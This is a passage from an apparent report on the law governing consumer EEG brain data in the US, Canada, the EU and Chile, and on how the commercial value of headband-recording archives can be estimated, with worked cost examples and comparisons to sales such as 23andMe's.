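Customers generally can't sue under these laws. State attorneys general enforce most of them, and California also has a dedicated privacy agency. Until the end of June 2029, Vermont's attorney general must give companies 60 days to correct any violation that can be corrected. Cooley's *Your Brain, Their Rules* (2026) describes two Illinois bills that would have given individuals the right to sue. An early version of a second Vermont bill would have done the same, but the legislature removed every operative protection before adopting it and left only a study.

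Some health-data laws may be more useful to customers. Washington State's My Health My Data Act doesn't name neural data, but its definition of consumer health data is broad enough to cover many EEG recordings. Companies need a customer's consent to use the data for anything beyond the service the customer requested, and signed authorisation to sell it. The act lets individuals sue, but it exempts properly de-identified data. Emotiv's separate health-data policy is probably a response to laws like this.

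### Federal law and orders to delete models

The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law. Antonopoulos explains in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy* that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, which can include the misuse of neural data. The FTC has to bring cases one company at a time, and it can't directly regulate medical devices. The limit on medical devices wouldn't protect Interaxon, because it sells Muse as a wellness product.

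The FTC can act against companies that mislead people or treat them unfairly, even when the data has been de-identified. A false claim that recordings are anonymous could itself be deceptive. The FTC's authority can cover both training AI models on the recordings and selling them, although no rule specifically prohibits either.

In 2025, Senators Chuck Schumer, Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey asked the FTC to investigate how neurotechnology companies collect, handle and sell brain data, according to ZME Science. The senators then introduced the MIND Act, which would direct the FTC to study the subject and recommend rules. The bill was still awaiting action in Congress in April 2026, according to The Machine Herald's *Neural Data Privacy Bills Sweep Across US States* (2026), an AI-written news article. The act would not by itself stop a company from training AI models on its customers' EEG data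 or selling that data.

The FTC has made companies delete models as well as data. The closest precedent for models trained on brain data is its 2021 settlement with Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app called Ever. The FTC alleged that Everalbum combined faces extracted from customers' photos with public images to develop face-recognition technology, which it used in services for other businesses. The FTC also alleged that the company misled customers about when it applied face recognition to their photos. The settlement required Everalbum to delete the models and algorithms it had developed with customers' photos and videos.

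In 2022, the company formerly called Weight Watchers agreed to destroy algorithms built on data its Kurbo app had collected from children without proper parental permission. In 2023, the FTC obtained a similar order against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over face recognition.

Orders to delete an entire model avoid the problem of removing one person's influence from it. They also take away the benefit of training on recordings before asking permission, because a company that only had to delete the recordings could keep the model it had trained on them.

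Like Interaxon, Everalbum turned material from a consumer service into a commercial model. But Everalbum had allegedly made misleading statements, whereas the main complaint about Interaxon is that its policy left something out. An omission can also be deceptive, but the FTC would have to show that it would have affected customers' decisions. Interaxon could reply that it removed direct identifiers and that customers had agreed to research. These cases ended in settlements, so they set no binding precedent.

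The FTC warned companies in 2024 that quietly rewriting their terms to allow AI training on data they had already collected could be unfair or deceptive. Interaxon's new wording may cover recordings from customers who have seen it, but it gives the company little protection over a model trained before the change.

### Canada, the EU and emotion recognition

Interaxon is based in Toronto, so Canadian law matters more to it than most of these American rules. Canada's federal privacy law requires meaningful consent, and usually express consent for sensitive information. *Would You Trust Your Boss With Data About Your Brain?* (Lost Coast Outpost, 2026) reports that Canada moved to protect its citizens' brain data in February 2026, and links to official guidance on sensitive information. The privacy law covers information when there is a serious possibility of identifying the person, so removing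 names would not automatically exempt the recordings, or any sale or training that used them. The privacy commissioner can investigate, but has to go to court to force a company to comply.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) doesn't mention neural data. At a 2025 debate summarised in Digital Watch's *Neurotechnology and privacy*, the academic Damien Eke presented this as a gap. The legal researcher Petra Zandonella replied that existing European privacy rights were broad enough and that a new right to mental privacy could create legal uncertainty.

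Zandonella's argument is fairly convincing for headbands. Under the GDPR, a recording attached to a customer account is personal data, and also health data if it reveals something about the person's health. A company generally needs explicit consent to use health data, with some exceptions, including one for scientific research. Truly anonymous data is exempt from the GDPR, but the law still applies if a company removes the names and keeps a way to reconnect recordings with accounts.

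Training a model on recordings requires a lawful basis and a purpose compatible with the one they were collected for. Selling the recordings also requires a lawful basis, and the buyer needs its own. In a 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, concluded that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous and that regulators could order a company to erase a model developed unlawfully. The FTC required Everalbum to do the same in the US. Customers in Europe can complain to their regulators directly.

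The EU's AI Act mainly regulates AI systems by what they do. Since February 2025, it has banned AI that infers people's emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. Stricter duties for other emotion-recognition systems have yet to take effect. They will require developers to track where their training data came from and, for personal data, why it was originally collected.

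The Act's preamble excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue from its definition of emotion, so a drowsiness alarm for drivers or a sleep scorer wouldn't count as emotion recognition. An employer who used a headband to monitor workers' frustration would likely violate the Act's emotion rules. Focus scores are harder to classify, because concentration isn't obviously an emotion. The emotion rules don't ban training a model on EEG or selling the recordings. De-identifying the training data would not make a banned use legal.

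### Chile's ruling against Emotiv

The clearest ruling on a headset maker comes from Chile, which amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and information derived from it. Guido Girardi, a former senator who promoted the amendment, bought an Emotiv Insight headset and sued the company over its handling of his data. In August 2023, the Supreme Court held that Emotiv had violated his right to mental integrity. According to Open Forum's *Your brain for sale*, the court ordered the company to delete Girardi's data and banned sales of the Insight in Chile until Emotiv revised its privacy policies.

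Emotiv argued that the recordings were anonymised, so it could use them as statistics. The court objected that Emotiv should first have obtained express consent to research. It ruled that information collected for one purpose "cannot be used differently without its owner's knowledge and approval".

That reasoning also applies to AI training, even though the case was about research. If a company needs express consent before anonymising someone's EEG for a study, it should presumably need the same consent to train a commercial model on the data or to sell it. But the order concerned one man's data and one product, and Chilean rulings of this kind bind only the parties. Emotiv's 2025 policy still relied on the licence agreement for research using anonymised EEG, at least for customers outside Chile.

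### International standards and the European ethics advice

UNESCO, the UN's science and culture agency, adopted the first global standard on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. It calls for strong protection of neural data and explicit consent, but it is a recommendation and doesn't directly bind companies. Governments would have to turn its principles into law before customers could use them to challenge a company for selling their brain data or training AI models on it.

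In an August 2026 report on justice systems, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to set clear limits on the sale, retention and reuse of neural data. He also warned that police or other authorities might obtain data from consumer devices, or that someone might use it as evidence in court. The report's recommendations aren't binding, as Inside BCI notes in *UN Secretary-General recommends banning coercive use of neurotechnology in justice systems* (2026).

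The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission, addressed brain foundation models in September 2026. Its statement, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *Governing neuro-AI*, argues that rules about individuals' data are not enough, and that governments should also consider the whole system of devices, cloud services, models and business practices that allows companies to collect neural data and keep reusing it.

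According to ERA Portal Austria's *Experts call for a new approach to Neuro-AI governance* (2026), the group recommended stronger protection under EU data law for neural data and anything inferred from it. It also called for safeguards where such inferences affect important decisions about people, and for a review of whether current EU rules are adequate. The group wants Europe to be able to develop brain foundation models responsibly, with public institutions capable of overseeing them, and did not propose banning them.

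A customer who refuses to share their EEG can keep it out of a training set, but an insurer or employer could still use the finished model on them. Preventing this would require limits on how the model is used, because better consent forms would protect only the people who supply the recordings.

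## What large collections of consumer brain data are worth

No headband maker has published a price for its customers' recordings, so the evidence of their value is indirect. A company can use its archive to improve its own product or to train a model that other companies license. It can also sell services to drug companies, sell or license the recordings, or get a higher price if the business is sold. Most of the public figures are amounts invested in EEG companies, and those investors were also paying for hardware, staff and expected sales.

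### Better products and subscriptions

Interaxon uses its archive most directly to make its headband more attractive. Muse has announced the sound-based deep-sleep feature and an AI coach called Enso, which turns brain and sleep signals into daily advice in plain language. Muse says its newest headband has sold out several times. A commentary published by the National Education Policy Center, an American research centre, calls Muse's EEG database valuable because the company can use it to build more commercial products.

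Interaxon doesn't publish its subscription revenue, and outsiders can't tell how much of it depends on the company's archive of recordings. Suppose 100,000 customers pay $100 a year, and a better sleep model leads an extra 5% of them to renew, which brings in $500,000 a year. If a model trained on a tenth of the recordings would have led an extra 4.5% to renew, the other nine-tenths add only $50,000 a year. A smaller archive could have produced most of the benefit, so the value of a very large one depends on how much revenue the additional recordings bring in.

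The Centre for Future Generations' *Neurotech consumer market atlas* covers 271 neurotechnology companies, of which 153 sell consumer products. AI is the core of the business for about 15% of those 153 (roughly 23 companies), and the rest use it to support a device, an app or a service. The atlas also reports that funding in the consumer sector far exceeds revenue, so investors are mostly counting on future income.

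### Licensing models and technology

A licence lets a company earn money from its recordings repeatedly without handing them over. Neurable has the best-documented licensing plan among consumer companies. According to Futurism's *Out Of Mind*, it offers its sensing technology to manufacturers of headphones, hats, glasses and headbands, who keep control of design and distribution. *BCI startup Neurable looks to license its ‘mind-reading’ tech for consumer wearables* reports that the company had raised $35 million the previous December to expand its commercial business.

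Neurable's licence fees aren't public. The licence also covers much more than a trained model, since a headphone maker needs working sensors and signal processing to use the model. Neurable told Tech Brew in 2021 that people own their data and that it had no plans to make money from selling data. That statement of intent is now five years old, but it fits a business that sells technology rather than recordings.

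Investors will also pay for stakes in companies building brain models. *A Face ID pioneer's NeuroAI startup raises $52M* (Dina, 2026) reports on Hemispheric, whose model, Descartes, interprets brain activity recorded from outside the skull. Descartes has 6 billion parameters, about three times as many as the largest encoder in *LaBraM at Scale*. The $52 million shows that investors expect such models to make money, but it isn't licence income.

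Models may also be easier to export than recordings. A 2019 article based on an interview with Bicheng Han, founder of the Chinese headband maker BrainCo, claimed that EEG data couldn't cross national borders but models trained on it could. The claim later disappeared from the article, according to Hunterbrook Media's *BrainCo*. If the claim is right, a company could earn money abroad from recordings it isn't allowed to send there.

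### Services for drug companies

Beacon Biosignals has built the best-documented business around home EEG. Patients in a drug trial wear its headband at home, and its software measures how the drug affects their sleep and brain activity. MIT News' *Beacon Biosignals is mapping the brain during sleep* reports that more than 40 clinical trials have used the device, for conditions including depression, schizophrenia, narcolepsy, Alzheimer's and Parkinson's. Drug companies using Beacon's technology include Bristol Myers Squibb, Novartis and Takeda, according to Medical Device Network.

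Beacon raised $86 million in a funding round announced in November 2025. *Beacon Biosignals raises $97m to advance EEG headband* (Law, 2026) reports that new investors later increased the round to $97 million, bringing total funding to over $132 million. The trade magazine Sleep Review reports that Beacon's foundation model was trained on millions of hours of data. It also lists Takeda among the investors. Takeda expanded its partnership with Beacon, also in November 2025, so it is both a customer and a part-owner. This shows real interest from a drug company, but Takeda's investment isn't an independent assessment of Beacon's value.

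Drug companies might pay for the service because averaging several nights of recordings per patient could let them run smaller trials. As a rough example, suppose half the variation in a sleep measurement comes from stable differences between patients and half from changes between nights. Averaging four nights per patient would cut the night-to-night half to a quarter of its size and the total variation by 37.5%. A trial that would have needed 100 patients would then need about 63. At $20,000 per patient, the company would save about $740,000.

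That saving comes from new recordings of the trial's own patients. An archive of other people's sleep recordings helps less directly, for example by training the software that scores the trial's recordings and by showing what is normal at each age. Trials also collect information that consumer archives usually lack, such as each patient's diagnosis, drug and dose.

Beacon's acquisitions suggest that it highly values access to patients. It already owned one company that tests people for sleep apnoea at home, and in October 2026 it bought another, Snap Diagnostics. The purchase more than doubles the number of patients Beacon can reach, according to *Beacon Biosignals buys Snap Diagnostics to scale EEG sleep tests* (2026), a Biotech Times article that AI drafted from the company's announcement. Beacon plans to offer home sleep tests with EEG across the United States from 2027. People take these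 tests for medical reasons, and their doctors will often record a diagnosis.

Interaxon also has research partners. It counts more than 200 studies led by outside researchers, and it has offered partners a way to measure blood oxygen at the forehead, which is useful in sleep-apnoea research. Roche scientists worked on the Muse age study, so at least one drug company has taken an interest in the consumer archive itself. But Interaxon hasn't disclosed what any partner pays, and outside researchers may simply buy headbands and collect their own recordings.

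### Selling the recordings

The closest thing to a public price for an EEG collection comes from a company sale. *Firefly Neuroscience acquires Evoke Neuroscience to expand commercial footprint* (Gullapalli, 2025) reports that Firefly paid $6 million for Evoke, half in cash and half in Firefly shares. Evoke's assets included more than 180,000 standardised records of EEG and event-related responses. Firefly hoped the purchase would help it build a foundation model of the brain.

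Firefly paid the equivalent of about $33 per record, but the price included the rest of Evoke's business, so the records alone were probably worth less. They were more useful than typical headband recordings because the people recorded had also taken standardised tests of brain health.

At that price of $33, Interaxon's archive would be worth over $500 million if the price applied to each of its 16 million sessions, or about $17 million if it applied to each of its 500,000 users. The second figure is more sensible because many sessions are short and come from the same people, but it still assumes that a meditation recording is worth as much as a clinical assessment.

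Firefly's large EEG collection has not yet made it profitable. Its revenue in its latest year was about $1.1 million, calculated by adding the gross profit and cost of goods listed on edgar.tools, a website that tabulates company filings. Its operating loss was at least $9 million. Firefly is still small and may grow.

A very large archive doesn't guarantee a high valuation either. *Sleep.ai Raises $5.3M* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the German-focused sleep company has 1.1 billion hours of sleep data, about 66 times as many as Interaxon. Yet its latest funding round raised only $5.3 million, about one-eighteenth of Beacon's. Sleep.ai combines data from some 800 kinds of wearable, and most of it is presumably not EEG. This suggests that investors care far more about what a company can do with its data than about how many hours it has.

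### When someone buys the company

Beacon bought the research and development business of Dreem in 2023. Dreem had raised over $57 million, and people had recorded more than two million nights with its devices, according to Sleep Review. At eight hours a night, that is about 16 million hours, almost as much as Interaxon's archive held two years later. The sale price would have been good evidence of what such an archive is worth, but the companies didn't disclose it, according to FinSMEs' *Beacon Biosignals Acquires Dreem* (2023).

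In its announcement, Beacon emphasised the headband, which researchers had already tested against laboratory sleep studies, and its use in clinical trials. Beacon mentioned the two million nights mainly to show how widely people had used the device. It didn't specify whether it would get the recordings or what it could do with them. Investors put about $28 into Dreem for each night recorded, but that money funded the whole company, including its hardware, so the figure doesn't show what a buyer paid for a recording.

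Other EEG companies have also found buyers. Cadence Health Capital bought Advanced Brain Monitoring, which makes EEG devices and home sleep tests, in May 2026 (Roy, 2026, *Acquisition Marks New Phase for Advanced Brain Monitoring*). Advanced Brain Monitoring was known for its research, so the buyer could have wanted its devices, its staff or its reputation among sleep doctors.

BrainCo's valuation is the largest and the hardest to connect with brain data. The company was preparing to go public at $1.3 billion in 2025, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Hunterbrook Media, a news outlet with an affiliated investment fund. BrainCo sells a $279.99 headband called FocusCalm, but it also makes prosthetic hands and knees, and robotic hands for humanoid robots. Funds controlled by the government of Zhejiang Province had invested tens of millions of dollars in it. Investors could have had good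 reasons to value the company highly even if it had no EEG archive.

It isn't clear that BrainCo has a large collection of brain data. A spokesperson told Hunterbrook that its app deletes each user's EEG at the end of the session. But the company's privacy policy allows it to collect EEG, and Han said in 2019 that it had gathered a "massive amount" of brain data. A former employee doubted that its fairly simple devices could have collected much. A buyer would need to inspect the recordings before assigning them any value.

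### Market forecasts

Forecasts of the neurotechnology market are a poor guide to the value of recordings, because they come from firms that sell market reports and they differ widely. The Open Knowledge Foundation cites a Fortune Business Insights forecast of $960.8 million by 2034. 許 gives $33 billion for the same year. Mindwise's *Brain Data Leak Out* cites Expert Market Research, which puts the market at more than $15 billion already and expects it to exceed $45 billion by 2034.

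The highest of these forecasts is about 47 times the lowest. They probably cover different products, since "neurotechnology" can include everything from meditation headbands to surgical implants. All three combine sales of devices, software and services, so they would not show what an archive of brain data is worth even if they matched.

Investment in neurotechnology, which is easier to measure than future sales, grew from €582 million in 2022 to €2 billion in 2024, according to the Centre for Future Generations. Much of that money presumably went to medical companies, including implant makers, whose products are unrelated to home recordings.

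### What it would cost to record the hours again

Another way to value an archive is by its replacement cost, which is what a rival would have to spend to record something similar. A sensible buyer wouldn't pay much more than that unless it needed the recordings quickly.

If a laboratory sleep study in the United States costs roughly $600 to $2,000 a night, including a technologist's scoring, each hour of an eight-hour night costs $75 to $250.

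A rival could instead give volunteers headbands. Each headband might cost about $280, based on FocusCalm's price, and the rival might pay volunteers $20 a night. If each person recorded ten eight-hour nights, the total would be $48 per night, or $6 an hour. If each recorded only one night and kept the headband, it would be $300 per night, or $37.50 an hour.

| Method | Cost per hour | 50,000 hours | 300,000 hours | 16.7 million hours |
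|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers at home, ten nights each | $6 | $0.3 million | $1.8 million | $100 million |
| Volunteers at home, one night each | $37.50 | $1.9 million | $11 million | $626 million |
| Sleep laboratory | $75–$250 | $3.8–12.5 million | $23–75 million | $1.3–4.2 billion |

The first total is for Interaxon's reported training set. The middle one is for the highest estimate, based on *LaBraM at Scale*, of how many headband hours its Large encoder could use. The last is for Interaxon's whole archive. If a model stops improving at around the middle total, a rival could record enough data for $2 million to $11 million. If it keeps improving up to 16.7 million hours, matching the archive with home recordings would cost $100 million to about $600 million.

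Interaxon pays far less for each hour because its customers buy the headbands, and many also pay for a subscription. The main extra cost is storage. In the compact form that fits 50,000 hours on a portable drive, the full archive would take about 124 terabytes. At two cents per gigabyte a month, roughly what large cloud companies charge, storing it would cost about $30,000 a year. Developing the headband and finding customers cost much more, but the company would have to do both even if it never trained a model.

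The estimates for home recording are probably too low because they leave out staff, recruitment and failed recordings. If a third of the nights were unusable, each good hour would cost half as much again. Paying a technologist $40 to label each night would add $5 an hour, nearly doubling the cost of the cheapest option. But a rival making new recordings could choose its volunteers, ask about their health and get their explicit consent, which would make its data better than the original collection for many purposes.

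### Why an archive might be valuable

The usual argument for a high price is that brainwave data is scarce. Bradbury calls it "incredibly valuable" because it is otherwise hard to get. This argument is most convincing for recordings made at home over many nights, which hospitals seldom have and which are well suited to training a headband's sleep-scoring model.

Long records of one person are even harder to replace, because a rival can't collect them faster by spending more. A company that starts recording today and needs five years of data from each person will have to wait until 2031. If a fifth of the volunteers stopped each year, only about a third would remain after five years, so the company would need to recruit roughly 30,000 people to end up with 10,000 complete records. The dropout rate among headband owners is probably much higher than that.

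Knowing people's diagnoses matters most for predicting disease, which requires recordings made years before the diagnosis. A smaller archive with known diagnoses could easily be worth more to a drug company than the whole Muse archive without them.

Old recordings could also become more useful as AI improves. Nita Farahany, a law professor at Duke University who studies brain data, told Hunterbrook Media that "what people had labeled as noise can now be part of the signal", and that companies can reprocess old recordings if they kept the raw data. This is a reasonable argument for Interaxon to keep its archive, since storage costs little, but a weaker one for a buyer to pay a high price today, because better methods might also extract more from public recordings.

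An established company has an advantage over new rivals because it already has customers and adds recordings every night. The advantage is greatest for products that use its own headband and smaller for general EEG models. Other consumer device makers also have large archives, such as Dreem's two million nights of recordings.

### Why it might be worth much less

Free public recordings limit what anyone would pay for general training data. A company building a general encoder can start with these, such as the nearly 80,000 hours in *LaBraM at Scale*, and add a few thousand hours from its own device. Several studies found that extra hours soon bring little improvement, so the remaining millions of hours in a large consumer collection may add little to a model's value.

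Missing labels reduce the archive's value most for focus scores and disease detection. A buyer who wanted to build a dementia test would have to pay for medical follow-up as well as the recordings. Missing labels matter less for sleep scoring, because technologists can label old overnight recordings from the signal.

Noise and the small number of electrodes lower the data's value most for medical uses that depend on activity in one part of the brain, and least for studies of slow waves or spindles. Poor recordings also reduce the number of usable hours. If only half of an archive passed its quality test, the price per usable hour would be twice the advertised price.

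Uncertain consent affects every use of the recordings beyond the original product. Hanley and colleagues argue that training foundation models on brain data "opens new normative territory", so a buyer can't rely on settled rules. If a buyer thinks a model is worth $10 million but sees a 10% chance that a regulator will order it deleted, that risk alone should take $1 million off the price, before legal fees and bad publicity. For a drug company, a dispute over consent could also delay a study that it needs for approval.

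The seller could fix this by asking its customers for permission. If only one in ten of its 500,000 users agreed, Interaxon would still have recordings from 50,000 people, about twice as many as in REVE's training data. Losing the other users' recordings would hurt long-term disease research more than general model training, because people who stopped using their headbands years ago are the least likely to answer, and their old recordings may be the most useful for that research.

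This suggests that an archive like Interaxon's is usually worth more to its owner than to a buyer, because the owner can use it for the same headband, app and customers that produced it. A buyer who wants general EEG data could more easily justify paying a few million dollars than hundreds of millions. A much higher price would make sense if the recordings came with diagnoses and clear consent, or if someone showed that models keep improving with far more data than researchers have tested.

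### Bankruptcy and the 23andMe comparison

A brain-data company that runs out of money may have to sell its recordings, and most of these companies' policies allow such a transfer. For comparison, the American genetic testing company 23andMe filed for bankruptcy in March 2025 with data from about 15 million customers. The drug company Regeneron won an auction with a $256 million bid, but the court reopened the bidding. TTAM Research Institute, a non-profit led by 23andMe's co-founder Anne Wojcicki, then bought nearly all of the business for $305 million.

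The price was about $20 per customer, but it also bought a testing business and a telehealth service, so the DNA data alone accounted for less. At $20 per user, Interaxon's 500,000 users would be worth $10 million, in the same range as the cost of replacing the hours of recordings a model can probably use.

DNA data also has advantages that EEG lacks. A person's genome hardly changes, so one sample is useful for life. Many 23andMe customers had also answered detailed questions about their health, and about 80% of customers had agreed to take part in research. An EEG archive without diagnoses or research consent should sell for less per person, although each headband owner has supplied many hours of recordings rather than a single sample.

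23andMe had also licensed its data, and the price of one deal is public, which is rare. In 2023 the drug company GSK agreed to pay $20 million for a year of non-exclusive access to part of 23andMe's database, or less than $2 per customer. At that rate, Interaxon would earn under $1 million a year. It might earn more by selling the same kind of access to other companies, but 23andMe went bankrupt despite such fees. Investors had valued 23andMe at about $6 billion in 2021, roughly twenty times its sale price four years later.

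The sale of 23andMe to TTAM alarmed customers, and more than two dozen states went to court over it. TTAM promised to keep the existing privacy policy and let people delete their data. By June 2025, about 1.9 million customers had asked 23andMe to delete theirs. A headband maker trying to sell its archive could lose much of it the same way. It would still have the models it had already trained, and a buyer might find them easier to take over than the recordings.
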